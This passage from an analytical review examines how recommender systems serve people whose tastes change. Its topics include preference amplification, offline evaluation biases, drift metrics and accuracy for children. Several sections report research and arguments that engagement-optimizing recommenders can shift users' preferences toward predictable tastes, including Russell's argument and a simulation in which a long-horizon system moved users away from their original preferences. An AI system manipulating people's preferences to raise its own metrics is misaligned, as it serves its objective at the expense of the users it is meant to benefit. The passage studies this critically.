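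The platform could also have reached ten items per visit by leaving p at zero and raising q to 0.9, with videos that hold Joan's considered interest for longer. Her benefit would then be 10. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell whether a change has doubled the value of a visit or destroyed it.

Some moreishness can be good for people, because videos that grab them may also be better. If v rises with p, for example as v = 2 + 0.8p, Joan's benefit peaks at 6 when moreishness is 0.5 and falls to zero only near 0.9. A platform that made everything as dull as possible would therefore serve her worse than one that offered moderately moreish videos.

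Joan's preferences are fixed in this model, which is about conflict, but the formulas also show what could happen if she changed her mind. The expected number of items per visit doesn't depend on v. Suppose p is 0.5 and her decision to stop drinking lowers the value of an average item in her wine-filled feed from 2 to 1.3. The benefit of a visit falls from 4 to 0.5, but she still watches six items. If the value drops below 1.2, she stops visiting. Anyone monitoring the length of her visits would see no change until she left. Her decision might also make her want to stop sooner, which would lower q and shorten her visits, making the change visible.

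These proofs are about a model and don't show how many real people are like this. One could also object that the reflective self isn't always the better judge of what a person wants. But assuming that the platform means well makes the argument stronger, because it shows that people in conflict with themselves can be badly served even when nobody is trying to exploit them. The sleep reminders raise the same doubt in a real case. They were a success judged by engagement, but the experiment didn't measure whether someone who watched an extra hour of videos at 3 a.m. was glad of it the next day.

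### Feeds that change what people like

In the models above, a feed can be wrong about Joan's tastes but can't change them. In other models, the feedback loop can also change users' tastes. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies a matrix factorization system that gives every item a score for each user. The score is positive if the user will probably like the item and negative if she probably won't. The paper assumes that people's tastes drift in the direction of the scores, so users like positively scored items somewhat more often than the system predicts and negatively scored items somewhat less often.

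When an item has a score of 0.5, the system predicts that the user will like it 62% of the time. With a medium setting for how easily she is influenced, she actually likes it 79% of the time. The system raises the score to correct its error, but she also starts to like the item more often. By the time the score reaches 1, the prediction is 73%, which is still too low because she now likes the item 85% of the time.

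Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, on average, the numbers describing such a user grow at every step and never settle. If the features of the items are uncorrelated, every nonzero score also moves further from zero without changing sign. In their simulations, which used 100,000 artificial items as well as real film and song ratings, users ended up almost certain to like some items and almost certain to dislike the rest.

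The proofs are sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If people always like things more than predicted, a system that learns from them will always revise its predictions upwards. The assumption also rules out cases like Joan's. In the model, a person always likes a positively scored item more than predicted, but Joan's feed gives wine a high score and she now likes it much less than predicted. So the model can describe how a feed might strengthen a taste someone has, but not how it treats a taste they have dropped.

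The same paper reports an experiment on Facebook users whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. For 37,000 of them, the system cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, while another 37,000 kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material compared with the second, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment doesn't test whether the feed had changed anyone's tastes. The results fit the inconsistent-preferences model better, since people responded well to getting less of what the system had scored highly for them, but they may just have welcomed some variety.

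Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make a similar assumption in a simpler form. They represent a person's tastes and each item as arrows of equal length, and measure her affinity for an item by how closely the two arrows line up, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Each time she sees an item, her arrow turns towards it if she likes it and away if she dislikes it. They prove that if a system shows one item over and over, her tastes converge on that item if she initially liked it at all, and on its exact opposite if she disliked it. If each viewing moves her by a step of 0.1 times her current affinity, an initial affinity of 0.2 passes 0.9 after only 25 viewings.

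A system that aims for high ratings therefore only has to find something the person mildly likes and keep showing it until she likes it a lot. It would score very well on the usual measures of recommendation quality.

In this model, the same recommendations can push two nearly indifferent people in opposite directions. Suppose one person has an affinity for wine of 0.05 and another has −0.05. If the feed keeps showing both of them the same wine videos, the first becomes an enthusiast and the second comes to detest them. Had it shown them something else, they might have stayed almost alike. Recommendations would therefore matter most halfway through a change, when a person is close to indifferent. But the model leaves out Joan's own decisions, so as long as the wine videos continue, she can't turn a slight liking into a dislike by deciding to.

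Dean and Morgenstern also design a system that shows a mixture of items whose effects on a person's tastes roughly cancel out, so her tastes stay close to where they started. This protects her from being steered by the feed, but it would be the wrong aim if she were trying to change. The same problem affects any objective that treats earlier preferences as the standard.

How much a system experiments also matters. Lankireddy and colleagues find that in their model, systems that mostly repeat what has worked can polarize users' preferences, but under certain conditions still learn what the population prefers. They also describe a study by Nguyen and colleagues of real users of a film recommender. The range of films recommended to these users narrowed over time, but those who followed the recommendations had a positive experience.

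Repetition can also turn someone away from wine videos. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that people quickly get bored with recommendations that are too similar. None of these proofs can show whether boredom or attraction is stronger in a real feed, because each model assumes a direction of drift.

### Does it pay to make people predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible*, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. He argues that the best way for a system to get clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find what people like. Political extremists, for instance, may be easier to predict than moderates, so a system that maximizes clicks would learn to produce extremists without being programmed to do so.

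The argument applies only to systems that optimize for more than the next click. Suppose Joan has mixed tastes and clicks on 40% of what she sees. If her feed uses five slots for material she clicks on only 10% of the time, her tastes shift and she then clicks on 80% of what she sees. The system loses an average of 1.5 clicks over those five slots and gains an average of 0.4 on each later one, so it has a net gain by the ninth slot. A system trained to maximize the next click would never make this trade, while one trained to maximize clicks over a week would. If the argument is right, people whose tastes are changing could be especially attractive targets, because their clicks are hard to predict now and their tastes may be easy to shift. This is speculation, and none of the studies discussed here tests it.

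The forum post accepts that a sophisticated enough system could do this but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, so the gain in predictability would be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. It also distinguishes changing what someone wants from giving them information. A feed that introduces Joan to a running channel makes her next clicks easier to predict, but she may have wanted something like it all along. A reply points out that Facebook had experimented with using reinforcement learning, a method that can plan several steps ahead, to decide which notifications to send. This shows that companies have tried the kind of system Russell has in mind, but it doesn't show that these systems have changed anyone's preferences.

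Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues later simulated the problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using artificial users whose tastes are points on a circle. Users in two regions of the circle choose less randomly, so a system can get more engagement from them. The users start outside these regions, and their tastes gradually adapt to what they expect the feed to offer. The researchers trained one system to maximize immediate engagement and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximize long-term engagement.

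The long-run system moved users far from their original tastes and made their tastes more alike. It scored higher on engagement, at 7.49 against 5.71 for the short-sighted system. But when Carroll and colleagues valued the same choices by the users' original preferences, the long-run system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The short-sighted system moved people in the same direction, though much less, so a feed can shift people towards predictable tastes even without long-term planning.

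The paper also tests a penalty on the long-run system for moving users away from their original preferences and from the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The penalty lowered engagement by about 30%, to 5.28, and raised the score by original preferences to 6.21. In this artificial world, at least, the designer could prevent most of the damage this way.

The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism can work, but isn't evidence that it occurs in real systems. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to include the regions where users are more predictable, and they acknowledge choosing the set-up so that a long-run system would act on its incentive to manipulate. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

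The sleep-reminder experiment shows why it is hard to measure whether a feed changes people's tastes. For weeks after the campaign, people in the group with boosted clips watched a larger share of the videos in their feeds, in almost every category. The feed may have made their tastes easier to satisfy, but Luo and colleagues think it had learned more about tastes that people already had. Either would increase the share of videos watched, so researchers can't tell which happened from a log of what people watched.

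## Recommendation logs: accuracy for inconsistent, exploring and changing users

Researchers can use recommendation logs to measure whose next choice a system predicts badly, but not to tell whether a feed has changed someone's tastes. Several studies have compared ordinary users with users labelled inconsistent, novelty-seeking or fast-changing. Most of these labels apply to people with unusual or varied tastes, who may never have changed their minds. One researcher directly scored how much users' preferences drifted and found that high-drift users got more accurate predictions from some recommender systems and less accurate ones from others.

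### Predicting a hidden choice

Researchers usually start with a log that a service has already collected. They hide the end of each person's history, train the system on the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden part. A common score is the hit rate, the share of hidden choices that appear in a short list of the system's top predictions. Suppose a shop's log covers five customers. The researchers hide each customer's latest purchase and have the system list ten products for each. If the lists include the hidden purchase for two of the five customers, the top-ten hit rate is 0.4. To look for an accuracy gap, the researchers would calculate the hit rate separately for customers whose preferences have changed and those whose preferences haven't.

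This is called offline evaluation because no user sees the recommendations. It is cheap and easy to repeat, and *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes it as the dominant method in the field. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) found that, in one branch of the field, 88% of studies were offline, 8% involved user studies, and only one paper ran an experiment on a live service. Most of what researchers know about accuracy for different groups therefore comes from data on people who never saw the recommendations being tested.

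### Disagreeing with other people

An older study appears to answer the question directly. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between the Consistency of Users' Ratings and Recommendation Calibration*, used a standard set of a million film ratings. They trained four recommendation algorithms on 80% of the ratings and had each one recommend ten films to every user. They then measured how far the mix of genres in the recommendations departed from the mix in the user's history:

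miscalibration = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a genre's share of the user's history, q is its share of the recommendations, and the sum runs over all genres. If 70% of a user's films were action and 30% adventure, a list of seven action films and three adventure films scores 0, while a list of nine action films and one adventure film scores about 0.15.

Mansoury and colleagues found that users with less consistent ratings got recommendations that matched their genre mix less well. The correlation between inconsistency and this mismatch, called miscalibration, was 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.53 for the four algorithms. But they calculated these correlations from the averages of groups of users sorted by inconsistency. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so the correlation across individual users could be much weaker.

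The result also has little to do with changing one's mind, as the definition of inconsistency shows:

inconsistency = average of |user's rating − film's average rating from all users|

Suppose Joan has given musicals one star for twenty years, while other people give them four on average. The formula counts each of her ratings as an inconsistency of three, even though her taste hasn't changed. If she came to love musicals and started giving them four stars, she would be scored as more consistent. The formula also ignores dates, so shuffling the order of her ratings wouldn't change her score.

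Mansoury and colleagues explicitly define consistency as agreement with other users, and connect it to the known difficulty of finding similar users for people with unusual tastes. *Self-EvolveRec* (2026) uses a similar measure under the more accurate name "conformity".

Calibration would also be a poor standard for someone who had changed. If the shop's suggestions perfectly matched Joan's history after she stopped drinking, they would include as much wine as before. So the study gives some evidence that people with unusual tastes get worse recommendations, but it applies to people in moral transition only to the extent that their tastes become unusual as they change.

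### Obscure tastes and predictable training data

Xu and colleagues, whose entropy bound gives a minimum for the best possible hit rate, also compared users by how novel their choices were. They scored each item's novelty by how rarely people chose it, averaged the scores over each user's history, and split each dataset's users into two halves by that average. By their estimates, the half that preferred rarer items tended to be less predictable, and the best trained model also had a lower top-twenty hit rate for that half.

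This accuracy gap again concerns unusual taste rather than changing taste. A lifelong collector of obscure folk records would count as novelty-seeking, but a teenager who switched from one chart-topping genre to another would not.

Less active users were also less predictable, partly because short histories contain less information about their stable preferences. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that the most active 5% of users in three Amazon datasets got much better recommendations than everyone else. About 80 to 85% of users in these datasets had fewer than ten recorded interactions. If depression leaves people with fewer recorded interactions, they could get worse recommendations even if their preferences hadn't changed. A fair comparison of users with changing and stable preferences therefore needs equally long histories.

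Xu and colleagues also asked whose data is most useful for training a system. They set aside some users with long histories as a fixed test group and drew extra training data from others. They added equal amounts of data from the most predictable of these other users, the least predictable, or a random selection. Data from the most predictable users produced the most accurate model, followed by data from random users and then data from the least predictable. The advantage was largest when they added only a little data.

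This gives developers a reason to neglect unpredictable people. If a company has too little computing power to train on all its data, it can raise its average accuracy by choosing predictable users and leaving out the rest. That could hurt people like Joan. The best guide to what she will want after giving up alcohol is what other people wanted after they gave it up. If the company drops those people because their histories look erratic, its system will lack the data most useful for predicting what she wants.

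The published comparison gives one average over all the test users, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happens. A company would have to check whether its choice of training data helped its predictable customers and hurt the others. The incentive is also weaker for a service that can afford to train on everybody's data.

### First-time purchases are harder to predict

People whose preferences are changing probably try more new things, and new things are hard to predict for any user. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (2021) separated products a shopper had bought before from those she hadn't. Systems always predicted repeat purchases better, even when new products made up almost 90% of the recommended basket. Repeat purchases are easier to predict because a shopper has bought only a small number of products and there are far more she has never tried, as *A Task-Centric Perspective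 on Recommendation Systems* (2025) explains.

Joan's hit rate would therefore probably fall in the month she replaced several habits, even if the shop's system had detected the change at once. A fair test would compare the hit rate for her first-time purchases with the rate for first-time purchases by customers who hadn't changed. Any remaining gap would be better evidence that the system was slow to adapt.

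Average accuracy can also favour systems that repeat past choices. The next-basket study found that a bias towards repeat items improved overall performance because those items are easier to predict. Most customers may be glad of a reminder to buy their usual items, but for someone who has just dropped a habit, the reminder is based on an outdated preference.

### Drift among Amazon reviewers

The most detailed comparison of users by drift is in *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026), which presents a new recommender system and tests it on about 99,000 people who reviewed electronics, clothing, shoes or jewellery on Amazon. Bae divided each person's reviews by calendar month and calculated a drift score from how much the mix of product categories differed between one active month and the next, how much the person's average rating varied, and what share of each month's products were new to them. The top quarter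 of scores formed the high-drift group and the bottom quarter the low-drift group.

The test mixed each hidden product with 999 others, so random guessing would give a top-ten hit rate of 0.01. Four systems produced these hit rates:

| System | How it represents products | High drift | Middle | Low drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | patterns in what people buy | 0.1017 | 0.0918 | 0.0800 |
| DuoRec | patterns in what people buy | 0.0605 | 0.0550 | 0.0486 |
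| UniSRec | text descriptions | 0.1158 | 0.1099 | 0.1286 |
| MEMOIR | text descriptions | 0.1078 | 0.0967 | 0.1239 |

SASRec's hit rate was 27% higher for high-drift users than for low-drift users, while UniSRec's was 10% lower for high-drift users. The people and products were the same, so the direction of the gap depends on the system. If the drift score measures change, recommender systems don't always predict changing people less accurately. The gaps may differ because text helps most with people who keep buying similar things, since the next product's description resembles the last one's. This is only a guess, because the systems differ in other ways too.

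The gap between high-drift and low-drift users can also mislead anyone choosing between systems. Replacing SASRec with UniSRec raises the hit rate by 14% for high-drift users and by 61% for low-drift users. High-drift users go from being ahead to being behind, even though the system finds their next purchase more often. A designer who cared only about avoiding that disadvantage might keep SASRec, despite its lower hit rate for both groups. However, the improvement for high-drift users disappears on a stricter measure that gives more credit for placing the right product near the top of the list. They score 0.0623 on this measure with SASRec and 0.0612 with UniSRec.

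### Variety looks like change

Bae concludes that preference change is common among Amazon customers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in category mix between neighbouring months was 0.795, and the typical user reviewed only new products in every month. But people with perfectly stable tastes could produce the same figures.

Suppose a man is equally interested in five kinds of product and reviews one purchase a month, chosen at random. The difference between two neighbouring months is 0 if both reviews are in the same category and 1 if they aren't. He picks a different category four times out of five, so his average difference is 0.8. This is almost exactly what Bae found, even though the man's interests never change. Real reviewers aren't this simple, but if most of them have only one or two reviews in an active month, chance alone will make their months look very different.

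Short histories can strongly affect such scores. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) divided news readers into three groups by a divergence score. The high-divergence group had a median of two clicks, and the low-divergence group had eight. Two clicks are too few to show the range of a person's interests or a change in them.

The other parts of Bae's score also have problems. Someone who buys headphones rarely needs the same pair again, so buying a new product is weak evidence of new tastes. At least half the users are already at the maximum for new products, so this part of the score can't distinguish between them. Ratings may vary because one kettle broke and the next one didn't. The score can also miss real changes. A woman who starts dressing modestly after a religious conversion may keep buying dresses and scarves in the same categories as before.

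### Other comparisons of fast and slow changers

Results were more uniform in an appendix to *GenCI* (2026), where all seven models tested were less accurate for fast-changing users than for slow-changing ones. Accuracy was the chance that a model scores an item the user liked above one she didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gaps were small, between 0.006 and 0.010. The paper's new model scored 0.9049 for fast-changing users, about the same as an older model, DeepFM, scored for slow-changing users (0.9051).

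DIEN, a model built to follow evolving interests, had the largest gap, scoring 0.9086 for slow-changing users and 0.8987 for fast-changing ones. DIN, a related model without that feature, scored 0.9056 and 0.8984. DIEN therefore did noticeably better than DIN only for users whose interests seemed to change slowly.

*GenCI* measures how fast a user's preferences change by the average difference in genres between consecutive items. If a viewer watches fifty westerns and then fifty documentaries, her taste has changed completely, but only one of the 99 steps in her history crosses from one genre to the other, so her average is about 0.01. A viewer who has alternated between westerns and documentaries all along has an average of 1, even though his taste hasn't changed. The measure would therefore class her as a slow changer and him as a fast one.

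Bae's category measure has the same weakness, since it compares neighbouring months. *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) also compares neighbouring choices. It found that systems usually became less certain about users as their interests became more dynamic, but it left out the quarter of users with the most dynamic interests because their results were unstable.

Shuffling the order of items in people's histories would help to separate change from variety. In *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the histories of 4,997 people on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Neighbouring items had an average similarity of 0.63 in the real order and 0.24 after shuffling, so the shoppers' interests came in stages, which a mere mixture of tastes would not produce. But a stage can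 reflect a temporary need, such as two weeks of looking for a sofa, and may end because the person has bought one. Researchers could recalculate Bae's drift scores after shuffling each person's purchases across months to see how much of the score comes from order and how much from variety.

### How much old history matters

The same Taobao study tested whether systems become more accurate when they use more of each person's history. Two systems used the latest 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 items. On Taobao, the extra history made almost no difference to accuracy. On short videos, accuracy rose and fell slightly without a clear gain. When a third system, GLASS, used 1,000 items instead of 100, its top-five accuracy fell by 7% on short videos and by 34% on Taobao.

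Li, Gao and colleagues attribute this to outdated or irrelevant items, though they didn't measure how much each contributed. Their method, which divides a history into stages before using it, did benefit from longer histories for short videos. Old behaviour can evidently be useful if a system can identify which parts still apply.

These results suggest that companies could often shorten the user history a recommender system uses with little loss of average accuracy. If a system used only Joan's last 50 items, her wine-drinking past would drop out of its input after 50 new ones. That might take less than a day on a video app but more than four years in the shop.

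A system can also become outdated because its developers stop training it. *Test-Time Alignment for Tracking User Interest Shifts in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) found that the later the test choices were made, the further users' interests had shifted and the lower the accuracy was. Change reduced accuracy here, but the paper compared time periods rather than changeable and stable users. Its example of a shift is a person who wants study materials during the week and something else at the weekend, which is fluctuation rather than a lasting change.

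One live experiment gives a rough idea of how much existing services lose by following interests too slowly. *Interest Changes* (2025) describes a model that tracks whether each of a user's interests is emerging, stable or declining. When the model showed people less of their declining interests and more of the others, the click rate rose by 0.38% and the time each person spent by 0.25%. These small gains are averages, so they could reflect a tiny improvement for everybody or a larger one for a few users. If the extra clicks came entirely from 5% of users who otherwise clicked as often as everyone else, the click rate in that group would have risen by nearly 8%. More clicks also don't necessarily mean that the people with declining interests were happier with what they saw.

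### Choices the log doesn't contain

Offline tests have another problem with people who change, because the hidden choice comes from what an earlier system showed them. If Joan's feed rarely shows running, she may watch a wine video to the end out of boredom, and researchers may later use that video as the hidden choice. The test would then count recommending wine as a hit and recommending running as a miss, even if Joan would have loved the running video. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) notes that standard practice treats items without recorded feedback as irrelevant, and calls this a systematic bias.

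An offline test could therefore score a system higher for acting on Joan's outdated preference than for acting on her current one. Larger logs don't solve this if they come from the same feed. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that even a perfect offline evaluation may not reflect how well a system works for real users.

Asking people about the system's guesses avoids part of the problem. In *CLEAR* (2026), 393 users of a video service judged 7,261 interests that the software had attributed to them. They accepted about 88.5%, which suggests that behaviour is usually a fair guide to interests. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had watched without personal interest, and 29% (about 3% of all the interests judged) were transient. But a passing interest differs from a long-held one that somebody has dropped,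 and a survey of users in general would include few people going through a major change.

Researchers can also introduce a change themselves, so that they know when it happened. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) splits a log into an earlier and a later half, then relabels half of the items in the later one so that the system treats them as unfamiliar. This tests how a system handles a changed catalogue, but the change affects all users at once and no one's tastes have changed.

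Researchers could imitate a change of mind by joining the first half of one user's history to the second half of another's. They could then measure recovery time directly by counting how many new choices a system needs before it predicts the combined user as accurately as it predicts the second person alone. Matching the two people on activity and on how common their tastes are would remove the main confounding factors. Mixing the two histories gradually would imitate drift. Researchers would still need to survey real users to find out how often they change in either way.

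## Recommendation logs: children and adolescents

Public recommendation logs rarely record who is ill, grieving or leaving a religion, but a few include users' ages, so researchers can compare how well the same recommender system works for adolescents and adults. These comparisons don't show a consistent accuracy gap. Young listeners' tastes in music change more than older listeners' do, yet children often get better music recommendations than adults, while their film recommendations tend to be worse. Most of the studies compare age groups without following anyone over time, so they can't show whether a child's tastes are changing or just differ from adults' tastes.

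### Five years of listening on Last.fm

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, followed 1,262 users of the music site Last.fm, aged 12 to 25 at the start, for five years from October 2011. They wanted 100 people of each age but found only 23 twelve-year-olds and 42 thirteen-year-olds who met their conditions, so the results for the youngest users are the least certain.

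Researchers often simulate young users because experimenting on real ones is ethically difficult and data about them are scarce. These simulations usually assume that people will keep choosing as they did before. Ungruh and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing simulated listening with what the same people actually played.

The first six months of listening gave each user's initial tastes. After that, a recommender system suggested ten artists to each simulated user every week, the simulated user picked some of them, and the system retrained on those picks. The picks depended on a score for each genre:

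genre score = t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + …

Here t₁ is the number of hours since the user listened to one artist in the genre, t₂ is the same for another artist, and d sets how quickly old listening loses influence. Suppose a girl listened to ten alternative artists 1,000 hours ago and one electronic artist yesterday. With d at 0.3, alternative scores 1.26 and electronic 0.39. With d at 0.8, alternative scores 0.04 and electronic 0.08, so the one artist from yesterday counts for more than the ten earlier ones combined. The researchers chose the value of d that best reproduced each person's real listening over six months, then simulated four more years.

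Real users of all ages moved away from their initial tastes. Younger users moved further, and the 13-year-olds began to do so almost at once. In the simulation, age had no overall effect on this drift. With one of the two recommender systems tested, simulated 13-year-olds moved further than several older groups, but with the other, no age group stood out. The simulation therefore reproduced little of the extra drift among younger users.

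The match between simulated and real listening declined over time for users of every age, mostly in the first year and a half, and age made practically no difference. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of genres, the score for the 13-year-olds fell from 0.684 in the first month to 0.578 a year later and 0.497 when they were 17. Alternative music's share of their real choices fell from 17.1% to 12.9%, while its share of their simulated choices rose slightly, from 21.1% to 21.6%.

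Some of this decline may be noise. The 13-year-olds took up an average of 13.9 new artists in the first four weeks but only 6.8 in a four-week period at age 17. As with the Amazon reviewers, so few choices can make stable tastes look changeable, so the study may exaggerate how far young people's tastes moved. It also counts only the first time someone listens to an artist, so it ignores old favourites that people keep playing.

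The simulation learned from its own artificial choices, while a real music service would keep learning from what a teenager played, so the falling scores don't measure how badly a real service would serve her. The results are closer to what would happen if a service stopped collecting data when she was 13 and kept making recommendations until she was 17. The sample also includes only people who used Last.fm in all five years, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on the site.

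### Learning mostly from adults

Even a service with up-to-date data could recommend the wrong music to children if it had learned mainly from adults. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera tested this in *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, using data from 18,065 Last.fm users, 1,215 of them 16 or younger. They trained several algorithms on listening from the summer of 2013 and checked whether each user's top fifty recommendations included songs the user played in October.

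The children received better recommendations than the adults. With iALS, a form of matrix factorization, their average ranking score was 0.0269, compared with 0.0185 for users aged 17 to 29, who produced most of the data. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for hits near the top of the list. According to the researchers, the children's scores were higher because children, especially those aged 12 and 13, tend to play popular songs, which algorithms often recommend anyway.

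The team then trained the algorithms on the children's data alone. For iALS, the ranking score hardly changed, and the recommended genres matched the children's listening slightly better. RP3β follows links from a user's songs to other people who played them, and then to those people's songs. Its score fell from 0.0146 to 0.0026. The simplest method, which recommends the most popular songs to everyone, improved from 0.0061 to 0.0112. Only 46% of the fifty most popular songs overall were also in the children's top fifty.

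Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, repeated the comparison with film ratings, a different set of music data and records of people's reading. The main adult group was aged 18 to 49 for films and books and 17 to 29 for music. The ranking scores were:

| Data | Algorithm | Main adult group | Children | Children, with training on children only |
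|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | iALS | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.197 |
| Films | RP3β | 0.308 | 0.287 | 0.222 |
| Films | most popular | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.152 |
| Music | iALS | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Music | RP3β | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Music | most popular | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Books | iALS | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.034 |
| Books | RP3β | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.028 |
| Books | most popular | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

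For films, children had lower scores than the main adult group with all three algorithms, though the difference for RP3β could be due to chance on this measure. For music, children had higher scores with all three. None of the differences for books was statistically significant, but the genres of the recommended books matched children's reading less closely than adults'. The kind of product mattered more than whether the algorithm was iALS or RP3β.

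Popularity again explains part of the pattern. The songs children played were more popular than those adults played, but the films and books they chose were less popular than those chosen by the main adult group. An algorithm that favours popular items will therefore tend to serve children well for music but poorly for films.

Training on children alone made both personalized algorithms less accurate for all three kinds of product, including iALS, which had performed well in the first study. Ungruh and colleagues suggest that children may be hard to predict, so that algorithms also need adults' data, or that the smaller training set contained too little information. The size of the losses fits a shortage of data. Scores fell by 9 to 13% for music (1,878 children), 23 to 33% for films (218 children) and about 70% for books (266 children). The children's book data covered only 2,196 of the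 16,477 titles, and the algorithms couldn't recommend a title that none of these children had read. A fairer test would compare training on children with training on an equally small random sample of users.

### Why errors in play counts can mislead

An older study, Schedl and Bauer's *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2017), seems to show that young people are far easier to predict than adults. It used matrix factorization to predict how often Last.fm users played each artist. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the typical error was 7.8 for users up to 18 and 77.5 for adults. A model trained on everyone had an error of 29.1. Schedl and Bauer conclude that services should tailor recommendations to young people's age groups, because young listeners benefit from the data of like-minded peers.

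The errors may not be comparable, because the researchers rescaled each person's play counts separately. Suppose a girl plays her favourite artist 1,000 times and a man plays his 20 times. After rescaling, both favourites count as 1,000. If the model's prediction for another artist is wrong by five plays, the error is 5 for the girl and 250 for the man. People who play their favourites over and over will appear easier to predict, even if the model captures their tastes no better.

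Children probably do replay music more than adults do. In the music data used for the replication, children played each song about five times a year on average, compared with about three times for the main adult group and just over twice for people over 29. These figures are for songs rather than artists, so they can't show how much of the gap Schedl and Bauer found comes from the scale.

The adult errors also look odd. Schedl and Bauer report both the average size of the errors (76.1) and a measure that gives extra weight to large ones (77.5). The two can be this close only if nearly all the errors are about the same size. If the model had predicted some artists much better than others, the errors would have varied more. A model that predicted about 76 too high for almost everything would produce this result, so the adult model may just have been badly fitted.

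The comparison also doesn't show that tailoring helped, because it uses young people's error under their own model and everyone's error under the general model. To measure the benefit, the researchers would have to test both models on the same young people.

Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, avoided the problem of scale by scoring ranked lists. They found that music recommendations got steadily worse with age, and saw a similar trend in film ratings. The later replication used film ratings from the same 6,040 people but found children worse off than most adults. Only 222 of those people were under 18, so different ways of preparing the data may have been enough to change the result.

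Age was also a weaker predictor of accuracy than how much people used the service and how popular their tastes were. Among Last.fm listeners aged 18 or younger, 11% were in the lowest of seven bands for usage, compared with 24% of those aged 34 and over. Young people may therefore get better music recommendations partly because they listen more. But Neophytou and colleagues point out that poor recommendations may instead lead people to use the service less or leave. Any children who left for that reason would be missing from the service's log.

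### Three explanations for an age gap

When children do get worse recommendations, there may be too few of them in the data, in which case a service could collect more data from them. Their tastes may instead differ from those of most users, and the service could then use an algorithm that relies less on popularity. If their tastes are changing, it would need to discount old data sooner.

Scarcity of data probably matters somewhat. Neophytou and colleagues found that recommendations were better for users from countries with more people in the data. But scarcity can't be the only factor, because children were also a small minority in the music data and still got better recommendations than adults. Researchers could test for scarcity by randomly removing adults until both age groups were the same size. If children's scores then matched those of the remaining adults, scarcity would explain the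 gap.

There is better evidence for the explanation that children's tastes differ from adults'. In the first study by Ungruh and colleagues, listeners up to age 19 played genres closer to the average child's, while those aged 20 and over played genres closer to the average adult's. The pattern for popular music and less popular films also fits this explanation. A gap caused by the popularity of children's choices should mostly disappear if researchers compare children with equally active adults whose tastes are equally popular.

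The comparisons of age groups provide almost no evidence about changing tastes. The film and book tests didn't use dates, and the first music study deliberately analyzed each year of listening separately. The film results also suggest that one age group can get worse recommendations than another for reasons other than changing tastes. People over 50 got recommendations about as poor as children's, although personality surveys find that older adults are among the most stable people.

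Researchers could isolate the effect of changing tastes by varying the age of the data used to describe each person. For example, they could take several hundred fourteen-year-olds who have used a music service regularly for two years and predict each child's listening for the same month twice, once from a recent stretch of listening and once from an equally long stretch a year earlier. They would keep the rest of the training data the same, then repeat the test with thirty-year-olds who are equally active and whose tastes are equally popular.

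If the children's hit rate fell from 0.30 with recent data to 0.18 with old data, while the adults' fell from 0.30 to 0.26, the children would have lost eight percentage points more than the adults. Scarcity and unusual tastes would affect both predictions for a child similarly, so they couldn't easily explain the extra loss. Changes in what was popular would affect the adults too. A two-month gap between the recent listening and the predicted month would help exclude passing crazes. The researchers could then measure the recovery time by adding the recent listening back to the old history a week at a time.

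This design still uses age as a stand-in for change, and many fourteen-year-olds may have quite stable tastes. Researchers could also compare children of the same age, such as teenagers who had just changed schools and classmates who hadn't, to see whether recommendations were less accurate for those who had moved. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) offers a model. It matched listeners who had moved to another state with listeners of the same gender and age group who had stayed, and found that people's tastes were generally robust but reflected both where they had lived before and where they lived now.

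Suitable data are hard to find. *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?* (Ungruh, 2025) reports that the Last.fm data behind the five-year simulation are no longer public and that the film ratings don't give exact ages for the under-18s. But the music data used in the replication include both ages and dates, so researchers could make at least the first comparison now.

### When past viewing is the wrong guide

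A system could follow a child's tastes perfectly and still serve her badly. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2026) compared recommendations with the age ratings of films and Japanese animation (anime). The film data were the same as before. The anime data came from MyAnimeList, a site where people log what they have watched, and included about 6,500 users aged 13 to 17.

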